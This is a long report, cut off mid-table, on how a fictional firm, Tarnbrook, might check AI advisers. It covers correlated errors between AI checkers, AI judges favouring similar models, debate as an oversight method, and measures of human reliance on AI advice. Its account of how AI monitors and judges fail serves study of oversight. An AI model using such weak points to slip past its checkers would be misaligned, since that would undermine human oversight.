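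Neither study gives Tarnbrook a usable false-alarm rate. Almost any scientific paper has something worth criticising, whereas about 97% of Tarnbrook's recommendations are sound. A critic that made five comments on every document would produce 10,000 comments a year, nearly all of them about good purchases.

### Correlated errors between models

Adding a second checker seems an obvious way to catch more errors. Suppose each of two checkers misses 30% of unsound recommendations. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If the misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

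0.3² + r × 0.3 × 0.7.

If two AI checkers each miss 30% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 19.5% of errors. The second checker then catches about a third of what the first one missed, instead of the 70% it would catch if their misses were independent.

Tarnbrook also has to decide whether to investigate when either checker objects or only when both do. Suppose there are 68 unsound recommendations among the 2,000, each checker wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, and the false alarms are as correlated as the misses:

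| Investigate when | Correlation | Unsound recommendations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only checker objects | – | 48 | 193 |
| Either of two objects | 0 | 62 | 367 |
| Either of two objects | 0.5 | 55 | 280 |
| Both object | 0 | 33 | 19 |
| Both object | 0.5 | 40 | 106 |

When the checkers' errors are independent, a joint objection is right nearly two-thirds of the time, but when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is right only about a quarter of the time.

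Real models' errors are often at least this correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

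Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two answers was better and were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The formula that adjusts for late deliveries with a shared cause also works here. It gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4, so the three models provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

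Using models from different companies didn't help much in that study. Leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Google's own models. Adding five small, less accurate models to six leading ones doubled the independent evidence, from 1.9 judges' worth to 3.8. But on one set of questions, this mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%), though the mixed panel did better on another set.

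Even a unanimous panel can be wrong surprisingly often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The study counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Still, the panel was hardly better than its best member on one set of questions and worse on two others.

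Pooling several systems did raise the number of errors caught in Litvak's study, from 71 to 93, but he counted an error as caught if any system found it, while a panel usually takes a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Pooling objections therefore makes sense if someone can check which ones are right.

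Litvak's systems also shared more misses than you would expect from the total of 93. All 11 setups missed the same seven errors, when even one such error would have been very unlikely if their misses had been independent. Some setups were versions of the same model, and some errors were probably hard for any reader to catch.

For the plant, the board might ask three AI models to forecast demand and feel reassured when they agree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.77, three forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones, so the second and third models would add little.

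#### Whether models favour similar models

A checker that shares the adviser's mistakes will tend to approve them. If both rely on the false premise that a tariff has ended, the checker will miss the error in a recommendation based on the lower price. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

Using a different company's model doesn't fully solve this either. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025), nine models judged answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the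 questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The models tested are now old, but the study also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

### Debate before a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

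The early experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for a single answer. Michael and colleagues (2023) used human judges and gave the debaters a text that the judges couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in a similar setting. Judges in both studies were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judges could see the same information as the debaters, debate wasn't consistently better than having the judges answer directly.

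Two features of these experiments made debate look better than it might at a company. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the benefit came from debaters quoting the hidden text. Consultancy was also a weak baseline, because the researchers often told the adviser to defend the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues note that in experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Tarnbrook's system instead recommends the option it rates best, which is harder for debate to improve on.

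The newest evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technical developments. About half the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is encouraging but not much better than the 50% that guessing would achieve. Questioning a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

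Accuracy was higher, at 65.3%, when the researchers pooled several people's judgments after the debate and gave more weight to confident participants. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. AI judges gave mixed results. Without a planted belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

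Elasky and colleagues may have found why debate helps some AI judges and not others. In their version of debate, one model proposes an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a critic is free to agree or disagree. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to treat its objections as evidence without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so Tarnbrook can probably skip the rebuttals.

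Having models work out why they disagree may also be better than having them try to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this approach beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons that used AI judges, though debate became more competitive when the judges were stronger. For the plant, two models could identify the assumption that leads one to recommend building and the other leasing, and a market specialist could then investigate it.

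#### When people already know the AI's answer

In most companies, the person judging a decision has already seen the AI's recommendation. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people evaluate an answer they know came from an AI system. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first gave their own answer, then consulted a language model whose initial answers were right on three of the four questions. Half the participants also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers.

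Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone would have scored 75%. Seeing both arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, although it helped when the model's initial answer was wrong. That makes it useful if wrong advice is rare but has serious consequences.

In the second study, 106 paid freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They knew that most but not all of the answers were right. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

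After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers think participants became more confident whenever they confirmed one of the answer's claims, even if that claim didn't settle the question. A separate group of ten people researched the questions without AI help and scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, though such a small group could have included people who were unusually good at research.

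Tarnbrook could therefore ask one reviewer to research the plant question without seeing the recommendation. It should also get its critique from a system other than the adviser, because when the adviser suggests what to check, it may overlook the same things it missed in its recommendation.

### Admitting a checker

Before it relies on an AI checker, Tarnbrook should test it in roughly this way:

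1. Measure its catch rate. The quality manager runs it on the 50 planted errors from the buyers' test, which an expert has already confirmed. If it finds 35, its catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. She also runs it on the year's 30 confirmed unsound recommendations, because planted errors can't show whether the checker shares the adviser's real mistakes. The buyers caught all 30, so they may be easier than average.
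2. Measure its false alarms on recommendations that experts have re-analysed and found sound. These should be a random selection, because the orders that buyers wrongly flagged probably look more suspicious than most. If the checker flags 10 out of 100, Tarnbrook should expect somewhere between 110 and 340 false alarms a year.
3. Compare what it misses with what everyone else misses. The buyers missed 28 of the planted errors. If checker A finds 35 of the 50 but only 14 of those 28, and checker B finds 30 of the 50 but 20 of those 28, Tarnbrook should choose B. Together with the buyers, B finds 42 errors and A only 36.
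4. Retest it whenever the supplier changes the checker's model, settings or instructions, or replaces the adviser. A new adviser may share more of the checker's mistakes. Newer checkers aren't always better, either. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors and the older Opus 4.6 caught 59, although a gap that small could be chance.

Tarnbrook should keep the test errors secret from both suppliers so that neither can tune its system to find them. It should also replace some of the errors each year.

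The buyers should record their own judgment before they see the checker's output, as they should with the adviser's recommendations. Otherwise they may stop looking for faults that the checker hasn't flagged.

### Who checks the checker

A third AI system could check the second, but it might make the same errors, and someone would then have to check the third. Tarnbrook should end the chain of checks with evidence that doesn't come from another AI system, such as a delivery log, a signed contract or a full expert re-analysis.

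Researchers who study AI checkers also rely on AI judgements that they only partly check by hand. Litvak used an AI model to decide whether each comment matched a planted error, and checked only a few of its decisions by hand. Kim, Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms and measure how often reviewers made the same one. They first labelled 164 pairs themselves. The model correctly identified 87.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others, and the researchers used these rates to correct its totals. They found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

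Tarnbrook can correct a grader's totals in the same way:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

Suppose its grader has the same error rates as GPT-5.4 in that study and flags 120 of the 2,000 recommendations, or 6%. The true share is then (0.06 − 0.032) ÷ (0.871 − 0.032) ≈ 3.3%, or about 67 unsound recommendations. This estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, and would fall to about 36 if that rate were really 4.5% instead of 3.2%. The formula doesn't show which recommendations are unsound.

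A few hundred human judgments can therefore make thousands of AI judgments more useful, but the AI judgments can replace only some of the human ones. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the human-labelled data needed by more than half. If Tarnbrook needed 100 expert re-analyses to measure its adviser's error rate, it would still need at least 50 with a checker no more capable than the adviser.

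Experts also have to examine some of the recommendations that the checker approved, because any bad recommendations it missed will be among them. The owners have to supply any part of the rubric that depends on their preferences.

For purchasing, Tarnbrook can afford to do this every year. For the plant, it can test whether a checker finds planted mistakes in the building costs or in the demand model's arithmetic. But nobody can yet know whether a forecast of demand in 2032 is right, so Tarnbrook can't measure how often the checker would approve a wrong one.

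## Measuring how far people rely on the advice

Tarnbrook can know how often its adviser is wrong and still not know what its buyers do with wrong advice. Reliance is whether a buyer acts on the advice. Asking buyers how much they trust the system would be the easiest method, but it would measure their attitude rather than their behaviour. A buyer who distrusts the system may still approve every order because the production line is waiting for steel.

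In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. People rely on advice appropriately when they can tell whether it is right, and follow or reject it accordingly. Twenty of the experiments also asked participants to rate things like trust or confidence. They conclude that these ratings don't necessarily show whether people relied on the AI appropriately, partly because people can rate a system highly just for agreeing with them.

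### Why approval rates mislead

Approval rates do measure behaviour, and software can log them for nothing. But suppose two buyers each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right:

| | Right advice approved | Wrong advice approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A checks each order and spots every mistake. | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| Buyer B approves four orders in five without reading them. | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% |

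Counting how often buyers change their minds after seeing the advice has the same flaw, because it doesn't separate good changes from bad ones.

About half of the 22 experiments used a better method, counting both over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). This would distinguish the two buyers, but it can still count a mistake as over-reliance when the person would have made it without the advice. For example, if a buyer already expects steel prices to fall and the AI wrongly predicts the same, the resulting decision counts as over-reliance even though the advice did not change it.

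### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Most of the other experiments used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. They consider only the cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer, out of those in which they started wrong and the AI was right.
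- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep their own answer, out of those in which they started right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose Tarnbrook collects 80 such cases from its decisions about whether to buy a material now or wait:

| Buyer's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Buyer ends up right | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 45 (switches) | Relative AI reliance: 75% |
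| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 (holds firm) | Relative self-reliance: 40% |

The advice clearly helped the buyers, whose first answers were right in 20 of the 80 cases and whose final answers were right in 53. They would have been right in 60 if they had always followed the AI, and they fell short of that because they gave up 12 of their 20 right first answers.

The buyers can barely tell good advice from bad, which is a bigger problem than trusting the AI too much. They switched to the AI's answer 75% of the time when it was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong. The two measures, the share of right answers they accepted (75%) and the share of wrong answers they rejected (40%), add up to 115%. They would add up to 100% if the buyers had decided by tossing a coin, even a weighted one, because they would then switch equally often in both situations. With so few cases, the 15-point difference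 has a margin of error of about 24 points, so the buyers may have no ability to tell good advice from bad at all. Telling them to be more sceptical would make them reject more good advice along with the bad. They need information that helps them distinguish the two, such as the date of the price the AI used.

Neither measure means much without the other. For example, the radiologists who read knee scans resisted nearly all advice, good or bad. Their relative self-reliance was roughly 90%, working back from Campagner and colleagues' figures, but their relative AI reliance was only about 16%.

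#### Collecting the cases

Both measures require knowing whether each recommendation was right. Published prices show this for decisions to buy or wait. For a choice of supplier, Tarnbrook would have to have experts redo the analysis and count a recommendation as right if they judged it sound.

Measuring reliance also requires knowing the buyer's view before the advice, which is why 20 of the 22 experiments asked people to decide first and then let them revise. Asking for a first answer may make people think harder, so the results could overstate how well buyers decide if they normally open the AI's recommendation straight away.

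Cases in which the AI is wrong and the buyer is right are also scarce. The earlier comparison of 100 decisions had 10, so at 100 full records a year, Tarnbrook would need a decade to collect 100 such cases. Planting errors would produce them faster. If buyers write down a first view before seeing each of the 50 planted errors, and that view is right 70% of the time, Tarnbrook gets 35 cases a year, which it would have to report separately from real ones.

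Published results are a poor substitute for measuring reliance at Tarnbrook. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly members of the public or online crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most measured reliance on isolated recommendations, whereas Tarnbrook's buyers use the same system every day and might learn where it fails. Experienced buyers might also spot more bad advice than novices would, or reject more good advice.

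### Making people think first

Companies can try to improve reliance by changing how the advice reaches people. Raees and Papangelis found that such changes improved appropriate reliance in seven experiments, harmed it in five and had no clear effect in six.

Cognitive forcing, one of the more promising methods, adds a step that makes people think before they see the advice. For example, the purchasing software could hide the recommendation until the buyer has chosen a supplier. The review lists cognitive forcing among the methods that helped, along with getting a second opinion. It also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when a mistake would have worse consequences for them, as with an unprofessional email to their boss. The extra step may therefore be most worthwhile for orders that buyers wouldn't otherwise think about.

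Reducing over-reliance doesn't always improve decisions, though. Suppose the extra step raises relative self-reliance from 40% to 60% and lowers relative AI reliance from 75% to 65%. In the 80 cases, the buyers would keep 4 more of their own right answers but miss 6 more of the AI's corrections, so their total number of right answers would fall from 53 to 51. The stronger the AI is, the more often the buyer's mistakes outnumber the AI's, and the more right answers are lost when buyers become more independent in general. Yet more of the experiments measured over-reliance (13) than under-reliance (8).

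### Showing how uncertain the AI is

Another idea is to tell people when the AI is unsure. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this on 192 people with degrees but no medical jobs. Each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. They could also follow links or search the web. One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw the AI's uncertainty, shown as one figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step in the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

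The shading increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose both when the AI was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). The gap in agreement between right and wrong answers stayed at about 31 percentage points, so the shading made people follow the AI more without making them better at judging whether it was right.

People who saw an uncertainty figure for each step agreed with the AI no more often than people who saw none, but they checked less. They clicked on links about 32% of the time, compared with 56%, and searched the web 25% of the time, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. People seem to have treated the detailed display of possible errors as a substitute for checking.

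None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. One likely reason is that the AI's uncertainty figures were not very accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept cases in which the AI gave wrong answers with high confidence, because real systems do this too. The answers also came from GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. Tarnbrook could reasonably show buyers the AI's probability that an order will arrive on time once it has scored enough forecasts to know that the probabilities are well calibrated. Before then, the figure might only discourage buyers from phoning the supplier.

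### Alerts and recommended moves in chess

These experiments measured reliance one decision at a time. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied what happens after that decision, using chess, where the AI is far stronger than the players and its advice is extremely accurate. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games. In some games, the AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only alerted them that the moment was critical. In the rest, they had no help.

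Players who saw the best move played better on that move, but on the following moves, without help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Alerts improved the immediate move less, but players who got them slowed down, thought harder and also played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. Stronger players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from an alert alone, while weaker players got less.

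Every measure described so far would have missed the harm done by the recommended moves. The players followed correct advice, which counts as appropriate reliance, and the harm appeared in their later decisions. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes one player who admitted to getting lazy and trusting the recommended moves without calculating.

Laziness may not be the whole explanation. A chess program picks its best move on the assumption that the player will also find the best moves afterwards, and that move may lead to a position that only the program can play well. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues argue in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that such a move can be worse advice than a simpler one. Tarnbrook could have this problem if the AI recommended a cheap steel contract that saves money only if someone adjusts the order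 every week. If the buyers can't do that, a more expensive fixed contract would be better advice.

In their article, Poulidis and colleagues don't report how large the later decline was, and most purchases are less closely connected than moves in a chess game. An alert also helps people a lot just by showing them that a moment is critical. Tarnbrook could still try alerts on orders that affect later ones, such as a first order from a new supplier. It should then score both the decision that came with the alert and the next few decisions.

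### When people adapt the advice

So far, a person has either accepted or rejected the advice, but physicians treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often did something in between. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, they chose among 14 to 16 treatments, which combined different amounts of fluid with different uses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had already rated every treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers called the top-rated ones optimal.

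Each physician received one type of advice, and decided one randomly chosen case without any:

| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw the single recommendation did best, even though it was usually poor. Their advantage was statistically significant over physicians who saw options to avoid, but not over those who received no advice.

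Some physicians found conflicting options frustrating, and a plain recommendation may have let them focus more on the patient. The researchers had expected looser advice to give physicians more room to reason. A few physicians wrote that the AI made them reconsider the case, and one said it felt like someone was watching and judging the decision.

Physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% for physicians without advice. The increase was about the same for good and poor advice, so physicians were not simply accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. But when the advice was poor, they chose a neighbouring treatment 39% of the time, compared with 26% without advice. They might, for example, accept the recommended amount of fluid but change the drugs. These treatments were optimal far more often than those further from the recommendation.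 When the advice was good, physicians chose neighbouring treatments less often than they did without advice.

Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation. The evidence for it is only suggestive, because the increase from 26% to 39% could be due to chance. The physicians also didn't record a first choice before seeing the advice, so the study compares different people and doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. The ratings also reflect expert opinion rather than patients' survival.

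Even so, the study shows a serious weakness in yes-or-no measures. They would record 73% of the decisions made with a recommendation as "advice not followed", including those that used half of the recommendation. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance don't solve this, because they leave out cases in which the person and the AI both start wrong. The advice can still be very useful in those cases if it helps the person reach the right answer.

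Tarnbrook can avoid the problem when a decision involves a quantity. Suppose a buyer plans to order 200 compressors, the AI recommends 400, and the buyer orders 300. The software logs an override, but the buyer has moved halfway towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer) = (300 − 200) ÷ (400 − 200) = 0.5.

This measures how far the buyer relied on the advice, not whether that was wise. To judge that, Tarnbrook needs an expert re-analysis to estimate the best quantity. If it was 300, the buyer's first figure and the AI's were both wrong by 100, and the final order was exactly right. If it was 400, the buyer should have moved further towards the AI's figure. When a choice has several parts, such as supplier, quantity and date, the software can record which parts the buyer accepted.

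### When people can't tell which advice is right

Relying on an AI appropriately becomes harder in one respect as the AI improves. Its remaining mistakes become rarer and probably harder to recognise, so a buyer who overrides it is more likely to be wrong. Buyers might sometimes do better by following a rule.

The two measures show when. In the 80 cases where only one side was right, the buyer was right in 25%. Call this share w. Always following the AI gives the right answer in 1 − w of the cases, and always keeping the first answer gives it in w. Deciding case by case gives

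(1 − w) × relative AI reliance + w × relative self-reliance.

With the buyers' rates of 75% and 40%, deciding case by case is the best of the three options only when w is between about 38% and 56%. Below that range, always following the AI is best, and above it, ignoring the AI is best. When w is 25%, deciding case by case gives Tarnbrook 7 fewer right answers out of 80 than always following the AI would.

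But w may differ a lot between types of order:

| Type of order | AI right, buyer wrong | Buyer right, AI wrong | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials from regular suppliers | 50 | 5 | Follow the AI |
| Materials from new suppliers | 10 | 15 | Keep the buyer's first answer |

These two rules would give 50 + 15 = 65 right answers, compared with 60 for always following the AI and 53 for the buyers' own judgement. Buyers could follow the rules without being able to recognise a wrong recommendation, because they would only need to know whether the supplier is new.

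The sepsis study shows that types like these can exist in practice. The researchers also tested the AI on the records of 6,928 patients, and its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the physicians' actual decisions. That advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and among those for whom very different treatments seemed plausible. A hospital can identify both groups before anyone decides on treatment. However, a rule to ignore the AI in complex cases might also have lost the benefit of adapting its advice. It may be better to require physicians to make their own decision in those cases while still showing them the recommendation.

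Some evidence suggests that the people who most need a stronger adviser don't use one well. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) asked tournament chess players to evaluate positions and let them revise their answers after advice from a stronger or weaker player. Good advice didn't narrow the gap between the better and worse participants as it could have, partly because the worse ones lost more by sticking to their first answers. The advisers were human, though, and Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people without expertise relied too heavily on AI, especially for complex tasks. A rule for when to follow advice would help with both under-reliance and over-reliance.

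Tarnbrook's 25 orders from new suppliers are too few to be sure that the buyers are better at them than the AI, since the 95% interval for the 60% figure runs from about 41% to 77%. Tarnbrook should test the rule on the next few months' purchases, and again when the model changes. Buyers should be able to depart from the rule when they know a specific fact that the AI lacked, such as a strike announced that morning, but not because of a general feeling that the AI is wrong. They may also lose skills if the rule leaves them little to decide.

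### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

Much of this research aims at calibrated trust, which means trusting a system as much as it deserves. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers have extended this goal too far. In their example, a hiker asks an AI system which path to take before a storm. The system correctly recommends the shorter path and the hiker follows it, but the path has no trees for shelter. The hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. Shelter may have mattered more than distance, and waiting or turning back might have been better than either path.

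Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust makes sense only under three conditions. Someone must be able to say what the correct answer is. The standard for judging the advice must stay the same, which it won't if talking to the AI changes what people want. And everyone must already know the options and goals. Benk and Sokol call problems that meet these conditions "small-world" and the rest "large-world". They say that most of the difficulty in a large-world problem lies in working out the options and goals, and that a measure of whether someone accepted a recommendation does not capture that work.

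They also point out that following an AI's advice is only one strategy for making a difficult decision. Others, from a list by Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999), include adopting a rule in advance, such as Tarnbrook's rules for different types of order, and proceeding in small steps, such as building the plant in two stages.

Some researchers reply that the field needs better definitions of reliance, not a different goal. In 2024, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman proposed a framework that compares people's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Hullman, Kale and Hartline argued in 2025 that an experiment can't show that people decided badly unless it fully specifies the decision problem, though it can still describe what they do. Benk and Sokol answer that this requirement excludes the decisions that matter most, since nobody can fully specify them.

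Each side seems right about a different kind of decision. Tarnbrook's choice to buy steel now or wait is close to a small-world problem, and the reliance measures work well for it. The plant decision is a large-world problem, and the board could not learn from any reliance score whether it should have asked about raising prices instead. But Benk and Sokol offer no tested way to measure the quality of such a decision. They concede that judging the process is difficult, and that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. Large decisions also contain smaller ones that someone can score, such as the forecast of next year's orders.

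Tarnbrook can at least measure how far the advice on the plant changed its directors' estimates. Before seeing the AI's forecast of 70%, the operations director gave the plant a 45% chance of running at 80% of capacity or more. If the director's estimate then rises to 65%, it has moved 20 of the 25 percentage points towards the AI's forecast, so the weight of advice is 0.8. Tarnbrook can't tell until 2032 whether the director was right to move so far. But since nobody on the board had checked the demand model, the director should have to name the evidence that justified the change.

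## Finding poor decisions that nobody has noticed

Tarnbrook's buyers flagged 223 of the year's 2,000 recommendations, and experts re-analysed all 223. The other 1,777 passed review, and nobody has looked at them since. Some are almost certainly unsound, but Tarnbrook could easily go years without finding out.

### How poor decisions stay hidden

The simplest reason a poor decision goes unnoticed is that its result arrives late or never. Compressors that should last ten years may start to fail in the fourth, after the buyer has left. Tarnbrook also sees results only for the suppliers it uses, so it never learns what a rejected supplier would have delivered.

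Advice can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose the AI forecasts that Tarnbrook will sell 300 of its largest refrigerators next quarter, so the factory builds 300 and they all sell. Sales will match the forecast even if customers would have bought 500, because the forecast limited how many were built. To find the mistake, Tarnbrook would have to count the orders it turned away.

Sometimes a company measures success by the same figure that the AI optimises. If the AI minimises the price of steel and the purchasing department reports that price, a switch to cheaper steel that saves $200,000 looks like a success. The cheaper steel also causes $260,000 of extra scrap, but this appears in the factory's accounts, where nobody connects it with the purchase.

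Losses can also be too small to notice one at a time. If Tarnbrook follows the AI's advice and overpays by $150 on each of 1,600 orders a year, it loses $240,000. A single loss of that size would start an investigation, but nobody will spot an extra $150 on an invoice if prices normally vary by about $2,000 from order to order. The average of 1,600 independent orders would vary by only about $50 by chance, so Tarnbrook could detect the overpayment in the average if it had a baseline for comparison.

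### When accurate advice stops people looking

People may also stop looking for problems because the advice is good. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, show mathematically how accurate advice can make decisions worse. In their model, a person receives advice, chooses how much more information to gather at a cost, and then acts. One of their examples is a decision about whether to treat a patient, where not treating is always worth 0:

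| Patient's condition | Probability | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 1 |
| One that treatment makes worse | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Treating everyone would be worth 0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3 = −1.2 per patient, so a doctor with no other information would treat nobody. Instead, she orders tests, which are imperfect but raise the average value of her decisions to 0.364. The tests cost 0.244, which leaves a net value of 0.120.

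Now suppose she has an AI system that identifies every severe case and never raises a false alarm. She treats those patients, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Among the rest, a third have the mild condition and two-thirds would be harmed by treatment. Further tests could gain her only 1 point for each mild case, which isn't enough to justify running them, so she stops testing and treats none of these patients. The average value of her decisions falls from 0.364 to 0.300, a drop of 17.6%, even though the AI is never wrong. The patients who are worse off are those whose mild conditions her tests used to find.

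After subtracting the cost of testing, the doctor is better off with the AI (0.300 instead of 0.120), so she isn't being lazy. If the hospital pays for the tests, it may be better off too, so whether this is a harm depends on whose costs count. Chen and colleagues leave the cost of searching out of their measure of decision quality because the person deciding often bears it privately and others can't easily observe it.

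They prove that advice can't lower decision quality in this way when there are only two possibilities, such as a price that will either rise or fall. With three or more possibilities, the advice can settle one question and leave another no longer worth investigating. Where such harm is possible, making the advice more informative can make decisions worse before it makes them better.

The model contains no data and assumes that people weigh every cost and probability correctly, so it shows that the harm is possible, but not how common it is. But there is some evidence that real people search less. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment on medical questions, people who saw an uncertainty figure for each step of the AI's reasoning followed far fewer links than people who saw none.

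Tarnbrook could have the doctor's problem if its AI became very good at spotting suppliers that are about to go bankrupt. The buyers might stop phoning new suppliers, even though they also learned about late deliveries from those calls. Chen and colleagues recommend tracking this kind of search as well as the final choices. Tarnbrook's software can log how often buyers open a delivery history, and the buyers can note their calls. If calls about new suppliers fall from 40 a month to 5, the quality manager should find out what the buyers used to learn from them.

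### Losing the comparison and the skill

As people rely more on the AI, a company also loses ways to check whether that reliance is justified. Tarnbrook can currently compare the AI's choices with the ones its buyers make on their own. If the buyers start reading the recommendation first, their choices will move closer to the AI's, and there will be fewer disagreements to investigate. The old reorder rule will go out of date as suppliers and prices change. After a few years, Tarnbrook may have nobody who has ever bought steel without the AI, and it may have nothing to compare its 83% success rate with.

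It is less certain whether people also lose skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software can mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those they performed without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the study wasn't randomised, so differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the change.

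A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
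| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
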